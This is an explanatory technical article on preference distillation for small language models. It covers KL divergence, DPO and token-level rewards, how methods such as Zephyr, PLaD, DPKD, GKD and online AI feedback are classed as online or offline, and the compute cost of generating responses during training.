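# Online and offline preference distillation: cost, stability and off-policy training

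## What does a student model learn from a teacher's preferences?

Preference distillation trains a small language model to rank responses the way a larger model does. The larger model, the teacher, has already been aligned with human preferences. The smaller model, the student, is cheaper to run and fits on hardware that could not hold the teacher. Developers can align the student directly, but small models sometimes gain little from that, so developers add the teacher's judgements to the training data.

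A "preference" here is only a tendency to score one response above another. The word carries no claim about what a model wants.

### Next-token prediction, policies and pairs

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

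$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdot \pi_\theta(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. It stands for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy in this sense. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the finished response as the trajectory. A response that a model writes for training is called a rollout.

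A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Either people or another model can do the marking.

### Distillation by matching probabilities

Distillation is older than preference training. In ordinary supervised learning, the target is a single correct label. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) replaced that label with the full set of probabilities from a trained model, called soft targets. For example, when asked for the capital of Australia, a good teacher gives most of its probability to "Canberra", but it also gives "Sydney" far more than "banana". A single label doesn't include this difference between the wrong answers.

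Hinton and colleagues trained a speech model with 85 million parameters on 3% of the available data. With hard labels, it overfitted badly and reached 44.5% accuracy on test frames. With the extra information in soft targets from a model trained on all the data, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% that hard labels gave on the full set. The experiment tested sound classification and involved no preferences, but most later work on distillation builds on the same idea.

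A student language model learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token by minimising its cross-entropy with them. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that this loss equals the teacher's entropy (how spread out its probabilities are) plus the forward KL divergence. The teacher's entropy is fixed, so training can reduce only the divergence. A student can also train on the teacher's responses alone, which requires no access to the teacher's probabilities but misses the information they contain about alternative tokens.

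KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it depends on the direction of measurement. Write $q$ for the teacher's next-token probabilities and $\pi$ for the student's:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$$

Forward KL averages the disagreement over the teacher's distribution, and reverse KL averages it over the student's. In a simple example, the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. We can then compare two students, neither of which matches the teacher.

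| Student | Probability of A | Probability of B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 0.223 |
| One-sided | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.298 | 0.153 |

The even student is closer to the teacher by forward KL, but the one-sided student is closer by reverse KL. The rankings differ because the one-sided student makes token B ten times too rare. Forward KL weights this error by the teacher's probability for B, 0.2, while reverse KL weights it by the student's own probability, 0.02. If the student dropped B altogether, forward KL would become infinite, while reverse KL would be 0.223, exactly the same as for the even student. Forward KL is called "mode-covering" because it pushes a student to keep some probability on everything the teacher might produce. Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because it lets the student concentrate on the teacher's most likely outputs.

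The choice between forward and reverse KL doesn't matter if the student can copy the teacher exactly, since both divergences are then zero at the same point. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, proved that the two give nearly the same training updates once the student is close to the teacher. They differ when the student is too small to represent the teacher or starts far from it. In that case, a student trained to convergence with forward KL ends up with an average entropy above the teacher's by exactly the remaining divergence. Reverse KL usually lowers entropy, though Zucchet and Linderman found that it raised entropy in a toy model when the task became too hard. The choice matters for preference distillation, which uses 1-billion-parameter students and 8-billion-parameter teachers. Recent work on language models favors reverse KL because it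 has performed better, according to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026).

### From comparisons to rewards

Matching a teacher's probabilities transfers everything about the teacher, including its preferences. Preference distillation also grew out of work that deals only with preferences and starts from a statistical model of comparisons.

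The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each response has a hidden score, or reward, $r$. The probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the teacher has a 50% chance of preferring either of two responses with equal rewards. If one response's reward is higher by 1, the teacher prefers it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so a student can't learn the absolute level of a reward from comparisons.

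Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example responses. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which is better, and fit a reward model that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. In the last phase the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, PPO) adjusts the language model to maximise

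$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the first phase. The second term is a reverse KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, on diverging from the reference model. Without the penalty, the model could start producing responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

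### The DPO loss and the implicit reward

RLHF requires a separate reward model and a steady supply of new responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both. Their derivation starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

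In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales so that everything sums to one. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. But taking logarithms and rearranging turns the formula into an expression for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

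Bradley-Terry requires only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the policy's place, write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and maximise the probability of the recorded preferences. The result is the DPO loss:

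$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each of the two terms inside the brackets has the form $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is called the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable.

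Before training, both implicit rewards are zero, so the model gives every recorded preference a probability of 50%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, raising that to 90% means that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Spread evenly over two responses of a hundred tokens each, this is a change of roughly a tenth in each token's probability.

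The gradient of the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. In preference tests on summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO.

DPO's implicit reward is less accurate in practice than an ordinary reward model, although the derivation makes the two equivalent in theory. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) relabelled all the comparisons with their own reward model so that they knew the true preference probabilities. Starting from the same small checkpoints, they trained one model with DPO and another as an ordinary reward model. The ordinary reward model's preference probabilities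 were closer to the true ones, and it was also better at picking the preferred response among newly generated text. Preferences read from a teacher's DPO-trained probabilities are therefore likely to contain some noise.

### Rewards token by token

So far we have treated each response as having a single reward. But a model writes a response token by token, and *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can also be understood at the token level.

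Treat each prefix as a state $s$ and each next token as an action $a$. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after choosing token $a$ and continuing as well as possible, counting the penalty for leaving the reference model. The state value $V(s)$ summarises all the options at that point:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

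The second formula is the softmax, which language models use to turn their raw output scores (logits) into probabilities. So the logits of a DPO-trained model can serve as action values, and $V$ follows by summing over them. $V$ is high for a prefix with many promising continuations and low for a prefix with none.

For the best policy, the implicit reward of a single token works out as

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

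where $s'$ is the prefix after adding the token. This quantity is the advantage: the reward earned at this token plus the change in prospects that it brings. Add the advantages over a whole response and the intermediate values cancel in pairs, which leaves the total reward minus the value of the bare prompt. Both responses in a pair share that prompt, so the comparison between them is the same as before.

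A model trained only on whole-response labels may still learn which tokens were at fault. Rafailov and colleagues took a summary of a post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from an entry-level post to a management one. The token-level implicit rewards of a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO changed at both errors and hardly anywhere else. This demonstration rests on hand-picked examples, and Rafailov and colleagues called for larger studies.

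The theory also leaves these values undetermined, which matters to anyone who wants to use them. Adding the same number to every logit at a prefix changes the value but not the probabilities. With $\beta$ at 1, logits of 2 and 0 give the same policy as logits of 5 and 3, yet the value rises from 2.13 to 5.13. We cannot tell from the policy or the preference data which value is right.

### The forms a teacher's signal can take

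A teacher can pass on its preferences in several forms, and each form drops something.

| Signal | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of responses | Which response is better | How much better, and where in the text |
| Reward margin or preference probability | The size of the difference | Where in the text the difference arises |
| Token probabilities | The teacher's view of every alternative at every position | The line between preference and general habits of writing |
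| Advantage | How preference training changed the teacher's view of each token | The rest of the teacher's knowledge |
| Value estimate | How promising each partial response looks | Which next token is best; the absolute level is arbitrary |

Rankings are the most common form of preference data because they work even when the teacher is a commercial model that returns only text. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get them. An AI judge can rank responses from several models, or the developers can label the teacher's response as preferred and the student's as rejected without comparing the two.

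A ranking shows which response is better but not by how much. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two pairs that receive the same label, although in one, response A is only slightly more informative than B, and in the other, B contains harmful content. To keep this difference, Gu and colleagues had the teacher score several responses and trained the student to match the probability of every possible ranking. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests which responses an AI judge prefers, a 2-billion-parameter student trained this way scored 49.6%, compared with 46.1% when the same method used only the single best ranking. A 3-billion-parameter student gained less, rising from 32.7% to 33.6%.

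Gu and colleagues use a response's average log-probability under the teacher as its reward, but they note that this favors common phrasing. For example, "pros and cons" scores higher than "cons and pros" only because people write it more often. To correct for this, they also ask the teacher to choose among the responses in a multiple-choice question.

Token probabilities have the same weakness on a larger scale, since they mostly reflect ordinary knowledge of language. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, tried two ways of extracting the teacher's preferences. The first matches the teacher's token probabilities on both preferred and rejected responses. The second uses the advantage, which they compute by comparing the teacher after DPO with the same teacher before it, to remove what the two have in common. Much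 of the second method's benefit seems to come from using the earlier teacher. Without it, a 500-million-parameter student won only 31.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the full version, where 50% would be a tie, and a 1.8-billion-parameter student won 36.6%.

Token-level signals also require the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, because otherwise their probabilities cannot be compared token by token. *CTPD* (2026) proposes a method for models that tokenize text differently, a case that earlier work on preference distillation had mostly not addressed.

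A value estimate is the most compact of the token-level signals, with one number per prefix. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ko et al., 2025) computes it from a DPO-trained teacher's logits and uses changes in the value to give the student the margin by which a response wins.

### Why a small model may need the help

A preference pair gives the student at most one bit of information about two responses that may be hundreds of tokens long. The student has to infer which of their many differences mattered, and a small model has less knowledge to draw on than a large one. Gao and colleagues found that DPO clearly improved a 7-billion-parameter model but did almost nothing for two smaller ones, which they attribute to limited capacity.

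This does not always hold. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, DPO raised the 2-billion-parameter student's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.5% to 43.8% and the 3-billion-parameter student's from 27.8% to 31.4%. The two studies used different models and data, so size alone probably does not determine the result.

There is better evidence that a teacher adds something the student cannot get from preference labels alone. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that students always did substantially better when distilled from a preference-tuned teacher, and that the gain remained after the students went through preference tuning themselves. It also reports that a stronger teacher could be worse in pretraining, where Mistral's 14-billion-parameter student did better with Mistral Small 3.1 as its teacher than with the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3.

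A student's own limits still restrict what it can learn from a richer signal. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared teachers by how well their token-level signals pointed a student toward correct answers on two question-answering tests, so it measured correctness, not preferences. For a student with 0.6 billion parameters, the best teacher was generally a copy of the student that was shown a correct solution. Its signal was two to three times better aligned than that of larger outside models. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* explains that the smallest student could not absorb patterns of reasoning so unlike its own. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, an outside teacher with 8 billion did better on one of the two tests.

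## What makes a method online or offline?

A student learns a teacher's preferences from the teacher's judgments of particular responses, such as a ranking of two summaries or a probability for each token of an answer. Researchers describe how those responses are produced as online or offline, and as on-policy or off-policy, but they don't all define these terms the same way. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026), for example, uses "offline distillation" for training on text from either a teacher or a fixed dataset, so the term covers text the teacher generated before training as well as text it generates during training.

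### Who wrote the responses, when, and who judged them

Most of the confusion goes away if we ask about the author, the date and the judge separately.

Data are on-policy if the current student generated them and off-policy if they came from any other source, including an earlier version of the student. Zhao and colleagues, in their survey of post-training, count replayed responses from earlier policies as off-policy. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares the two kinds of data using the same task prompt and the same starting checkpoint for the student. A 1-billion-parameter student generates the training text in the on-policy runs, and a frozen teacher generates it in the off-policy runs.

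Training is online if it generates new responses as it goes, and offline if it uses only responses that existed before it started. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same distinction and classes the original DPO as offline because it learns from a fixed set of preference pairs.

These two distinctions often coincide, but they don't have to. Suppose a student answers 10,000 prompts before training, then trains for 100 steps on 100 of those answers each. This is offline because all the answers were collected before training. The data are exactly on-policy at the first step, since the student hasn't changed yet, but by the last step they come from a version of the student that is 99 updates old. If the updates are small, the student would still write similar answers, so the data stay nearly on-policy throughout, which is how semi-on-policy distillation works.

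Training can also be online and off-policy. *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection* (2026) adds a step to a training loop for reasoning problems. The teacher writes several solutions, and the method keeps one, looking first for a correct solution and then for one close to what the current student would write. This step is online because the solutions are written during training, and off-policy because the teacher writes them instead of the student. The only impossible combination is offline data that stay exactly on-policy after the student has changed.

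Preference judgments, like responses, can be collected before or during training. In RLHF, the student keeps writing new responses during training, but the reward model that scores them was trained on comparisons people made earlier, usually between responses from the initial model. *D2PO* (2024) describes such methods as online with respect to the policy but not with respect to preferences. As the student's responses become less like the ones people compared, the reward model's scores may become less reliable.

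*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with ordinary preference datasets. The feedback is offline, because developers collect it once and never update it, and the responses are off-policy, because another model usually wrote them. A method can fix one problem without fixing the other.

### Zephyr: a teacher ranks a fixed set

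Zephyr is a 7-billion-parameter chat model and a good example of training that is offline and off-policy. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, started from Mistral 7B and fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had generated. They then used an existing dataset, UltraFeedback, which its creators had built as follows:

1. Four language models answer each of 64,000 prompts.
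2. GPT-4 scores every answer on criteria such as honesty and helpfulness.

Tunstall and colleagues marked the answer with the highest average score as preferred and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They picked at random, rather than always taking the worst answer, to get more variety and harder comparisons.

Training goes through the finished pairs. For each one, the software computes the probability of both answers under the frozen fine-tuned model and under the model in training, and then updates the latter with the DPO loss. In terms of the implicit reward $\hat r$, with the frozen model as the reference model, the loss is

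$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Zephyr}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The subscript $\mathcal{D}$ in the expectation stands for a fixed dataset. The student trains on the answers in it but generates none itself, and GPT-4 was used only before training began. The method therefore needs little compute, and a typical run took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs.

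Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades. Llama-2-Chat, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, Llama-2-Chat had the higher win rate, 92.7% to Zephyr's 90.6%. Both tests measure preferences, but GPT-4 graded the tests as well as the training data, so some of Zephyr's success may come from learning GPT-4's tastes in particular.

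The fine-tuning before DPO was essential. When Tunstall and colleagues applied DPO directly to the base model, the model learned nothing useful from the feedback.

### PLaD and DPKD: the teacher's response beats the student's

Zephyr needs a judge to compare the answers. In *PLaD*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) do without one by assuming that a larger model writes better responses than a smaller one, so they always treat the teacher's response as preferred and the student's as rejected.

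The procedure starts by fine-tuning both models on half of the training data. Each model then writes one response to every prompt in the other half. Only when all the pairs are complete does the student begin to train on them, with a ranking loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PLaD}} = \max\big(0,\; m - \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_S \mid x)\big)$$

Here $y_T$ is the teacher's response, $y_S$ is the student's, and $m$ is a margin that the developers choose. The loss uses no reference model. Suppose the margin is 1 and the student assigns a log-probability of −60 to the teacher's response and −50 to its own. The loss is then 1 + 60 − 50 = 11. It falls to zero once the student assigns the teacher's response about 2.7 times the probability of its own, and the pair then has no effect on training. If a scoring function is available, a variant of the loss multiplies the margin by the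 difference between the two responses' quality scores.

PLaD is offline, even though models generate all of its responses specifically for distillation. The teacher's responses are off-policy, while the student's start out on-policy and become less so with each update to the student.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues used a reward model to test the assumption that the teacher's response is better than the student's. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, the reward model scored the teacher's response higher in 65% of pairs when the task was to summarise Reddit posts, but in only 54% when it was to give a helpful reply in a dialogue. By this measure, almost half of the dialogue labels were wrong, though the reward model is only about 70% accurate on these kinds of text.

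The student's win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by the reward model, still rose from 33.4% to 40.5%. For dialogue, the win rate rose much less, from 25.6% to 27.7%, slightly above the teacher's 27.0%. Replacing the assumed labels with the reward model's own rankings helped only a little. *PLaD* also notes that the assumption may fail for a student that has already been carefully trained, and suggests repeating the procedure as future work.

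Direct preference knowledge distillation (DPKD) uses the same kind of pair but generates it at a different time. Li, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, start from the RLHF objective and replace the reference model with the teacher. The penalty that normally keeps a model close to its own starting point now pulls the student toward the teacher. The derivation otherwise goes through as it does for DPO, and it gives

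$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPKD}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_T|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x)}{q(y_T \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_S|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_S \mid x)}{q(y_S \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $q$ is the teacher and $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens. The division by length stops the student from drifting toward short responses. Li and colleagues add an ordinary next-token loss on pretraining text so that the student keeps its general abilities.

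DPKD's published algorithm generates the teacher's and the student's responses inside the loop over batches, so the method as written is online. Half of its data, the student's responses, is on-policy, while the teacher's responses are freshly generated but off-policy.

The timing affects how such pairs change the student. If a student trained with the DPKD loss has come to match its teacher exactly, a fresh pair consists of two draws from the same distribution. The upward push on one response and the downward push on the other cancel on average, so the student stays where it is. But a pair from before training still contains a response from the old student. The loss keeps pushing that response down, which moves the student away from the teacher.

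Li and colleagues scored DPKD by how much the student's text overlapped with reference answers, which measures neither preference nor correctness. On one instruction-following test, a GPT-2 student with 120 million parameters scored 24.6 with DPKD and 23.3 with ordinary fine-tuning. MiniLLM, an earlier method based on reverse KL, also scored 24.6. Without the division by length, DPKD scored 22.8.

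Later comparisons do not always run these methods in their original form. To treat all methods equally, Gao and colleagues trained PLaD and DPKD on an existing preference dataset instead of teacher and student responses. With a 1-billion-parameter student trained on one of the two datasets, each won fewer than 30% of AlpacaEval comparisons against Gao and colleagues' method. This is a fair test of the losses, but it doesn't measure the value of fresh pairs because it used none.

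### Generalized knowledge distillation: the teacher scores what the student writes

In PLaD and DPKD, the teacher has to generate responses. In generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) describe in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, the student generates the response and the teacher only computes its own next-token probabilities at each position.

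Each step begins with a random draw. With probability $\lambda$, the current student answers a batch of prompts. Otherwise the software takes a batch of responses from a fixed dataset. The teacher then computes its next-token probabilities at every position, and an update moves the student's probabilities toward them. Over many steps this minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GKD}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[D(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[D(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)(y \mid x)\big]$$

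where $D$ is a divergence averaged over the positions in the response. It can be forward KL, reverse KL or something between the two. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary offline distillation, and setting it to 1 makes training fully online and on-policy. A value of 0.5 is a mixture, so the choice between online and offline need not be all or nothing.

Updating the student changes both the probabilities it assigns at each position and which responses it writes. GKD computes the gradient for only the first effect and treats the response as fixed text. Agarwal and colleagues report that this makes training stable and saves computation.

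Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with between 77 million and 800 million. Averaged over student sizes, the improvement over the initial student from on-policy GKD was 2.1 times that from the usual distillation methods for summarisation, 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for arithmetic. The first two figures are based on similarity to reference texts and the third on correct answers, so none of them measures preferences. GKD can still transfer preferences if the teacher has had preference training. Agarwal and colleagues also show how to add a separate reward to the objective, which is easy because reinforcement learning needs the same student responses.

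Song and Zheng use the name on-policy distillation for this whole family of methods, in which a teacher guides training on text that the student wrote. Comparing the full vocabulary at every position is expensive, so a common version looks only at the token that the student actually chose. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, write its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[-\sum_t A_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right], \qquad A_t = \log \frac{q(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

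The update treats $A_t$ as a constant. When the teacher assigns the chosen token a higher probability than the student does, $A_t$ is positive and the update makes the token more likely, whereas a lower teacher probability makes it less likely.

In the earlier KL example, the teacher gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the even student gives each 0.5. When the student chooses A, $A_t$ is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. When it chooses B, $A_t$ is log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. The student chooses each half the time, so the average is −0.223, which is minus the reverse KL. For a single sampled token, $-A_t$ is therefore a noisy but unbiased estimate of the reverse KL at that position, and the teacher has to supply only one number per token.

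Zhao, Fu and colleagues call $A_t$ an advantage, but it compares the teacher with the student, so unlike the advantage in Gao and colleagues' method, it doesn't isolate preferences.

### Online AI feedback: the teacher ranks two fresh responses

Developers can also collect rankings during training. Online AI feedback, the method of Guo and colleagues, is essentially DPO with a live judge. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out the loop:

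1. The current student writes two responses to a prompt.
2. Another language model, the annotator, reads both and picks the better one.
3. The student takes one step on the resulting pair.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OAIF}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;(y_w,y_l)\sim\pi_{\theta^-}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The expression in brackets is the same as Zephyr's, and only the subscript differs, because the pairs now come from the current student, $\pi_{\theta^-}$, instead of a dataset. The minus sign means that, as in GKD, the gradient excludes how the update changes which responses the student generates. Developers can replace the DPO loss with a squared loss or a ranking loss like PLaD's without changing the rest of the loop.

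This method generates both the responses and the annotator's verdicts during training, which makes it the most fully online of the methods that use rankings. It counts as preference distillation when the annotator is a larger model than the student. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, human evaluators preferred its results to those of both offline methods and RLHF on several tasks. Developers can change the annotator's criteria by rewording its instructions, without a new dataset.

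However, the student learns only from comparisons between its own responses. If both responses share a fault, the annotator's choice between them provides no information about that fault. A pair from PLaD or DPKD includes the teacher's response, which may contain something the student would never have generated.

In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) keep the live annotator but ask it for reward scores, which carry more detail than a choice between two responses. The student then trains on its own responses by ordinary fine-tuning, with each response weighted according to the scores. They found that the scores agreed with human judgements more often than the annotator's choices did. They also found that students trained this way did better than those trained with online AI feedback, both when judged by GPT-4 Turbo and on MT-Bench.

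### Online distillation with a learned reward

Jia (2025), in *Online Knowledge Distillation with Reward Guidance*, uses preference pairs to infer what the reward might be, then trains the student against that reward.

The online version starts with an empty dataset. In each round, the teacher and the current student both respond to a new prompt, and the pair joins the dataset with the teacher's response marked as preferred. Many different rewards could explain the pairs collected so far. Jia keeps all those that fit almost as well as the best one, a set that we can call $\mathcal{R}_t$ in round $t$, and looks for the student

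$$\pi^{t} = \arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}_t}\;\big[J(q, r) - J(\pi, r)\big]$$

where $J(\pi, r)$ is the average reward $r$ of the responses that $\pi$ writes. The inner maximisation finds the plausible reward on which the student is furthest behind the teacher, and the outer minimisation closes that gap. Suppose the pairs are equally consistent with a reward for detail and a reward for politeness. A student that already matches the teacher's detail but not its politeness will train on politeness. If the developers had picked the reward for detail, the student would have had nothing left to learn.

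Jia proves that the student's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows about as fast as the square root of $T$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes the true reward is a linear function of fixed features, which is a strong assumption about human preferences.

This method is harder to label than the others. It is online because every round adds a new pair, but it also keeps the old pairs. In round 1,000, only one pair in the dataset comes from the current student and 999 involve earlier versions, so most of the preference data are off-policy even on the student's side.

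Jia also has a version called offline, though the term describes only its fixed dataset of preference pairs. The objective still contains $J(\pi, r)$, an average over responses from the student being trained, and estimating that average directly requires new responses from the student.

### The methods side by side

Methods that use a teacher's token-level signals can be classified by the same three questions. Gao and colleagues' dual-constrained knowledge distillation (DCKD) matches token probabilities, and their advantage-guided distillation (ADPA) applies the advantage to the student's own text. TVKD is Kwon and colleagues' value-based method. Reward model distillation trains a student to reproduce a reward model's margins.

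| Method | Who wrote the responses | When | Who or what judges them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Four other models | Before training | GPT-4 | Offline, off-policy |
| DCKD | Sources of the preference dataset | Before training | Teacher's token probabilities | Offline, off-policy |
| TVKD | Sources of the preference dataset | Before training | Dataset's ranking and teacher's values | Offline, off-policy |
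| Reward model distillation | Sources of the preference dataset | Before training | A reward model | Offline, off-policy |
| PLaD | Teacher and initial student | Before training | Nobody: the teacher wins by assumption | Offline, half nearly on-policy |
| ADPA | Initial student | Before training | Teacher's advantage at each token | Offline, nearly on-policy |
| Semi-on-policy distillation | Initial student | Before training | Teacher's token probabilities | Offline, nearly on-policy |
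| DPKD | Teacher and current student | During training | Nobody: the teacher wins by assumption | Online, half on-policy |
| GKD with $\lambda = 1$ | Current student | During training | Teacher's token probabilities | Online, on-policy |
| Online AI feedback | Current student | During training | Annotator model | Online, on-policy |
| Jia's online method | Teacher and student, with old pairs kept | During training | A learned reward, fitted to assumed labels | Online, pairs mostly off-policy |

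Published labels often differ from these. Kwon and colleagues class PLaD, DPKD, ADPA, GKD and sequence-level distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's responses, as online. They describe a setting as online when rollouts from the teacher or the student can guide training, and all five use such rollouts. If we go by when the responses are generated, only DPKD and GKD are online. Agarwal and colleagues describe sequence-level distillation as training on a fixed set of teacher outputs, and PLaD builds all its pairs before the first update.

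In ADPA, the fine-tuned student writes a response to each prompt in a preference dataset before optimisation starts. Gao and colleagues call these responses "on-policy data" in their diagram of the method, but call the optimisation offline in their analysis. Both descriptions are reasonable, because training starts from the same student that wrote the responses, and the responses then stay fixed. Gao and colleagues also computed the teacher's advantages in advance, for roughly the 50 most likely tokens at each position, and stored them, which was possible only because the responses never changed. A stronger variant, ADPA+, first trains the student with DCKD and has the improved student write the responses, but these too stay fixed throughout the final stage.

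How we label methods affects how we should read criticism of online methods. Kwon and colleagues write that these methods often suffer from high compute use and instability "due to sampling during training". That can apply to DPKD and GKD. PLaD and ADPA generate outputs once and then train on a fixed dataset, so sampling during training can't explain any high compute use or instability they have.

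## Why is it expensive to generate responses during training?

Every method in the last section uses compute to update the student, and most also use it to score responses with the teacher. An online method also has to generate the responses, and because they are new each time, the teacher has to score them each time. Both models also have to stay in memory throughout training, and some of the hardware sits idle while one stage waits for another.

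### Counting the operations for one pair

As a common rule of thumb, a forward pass through a language model takes 2 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from a teacher with 8 billion, and each preference pair consists of two 300-token responses.

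| Work on one pair | Trillions of operations | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student generates 600 tokens | 1.2 | Never | Every pass |
| Teacher scores 600 tokens | 9.6 | Once | Every pass |
| Student trains on 600 tokens | 3.6 | Every pass | Every pass |
| **Total for one pass** | | **13.2** | **14.4** |
| **Total for three passes** | | **20.4** | **43.2** |

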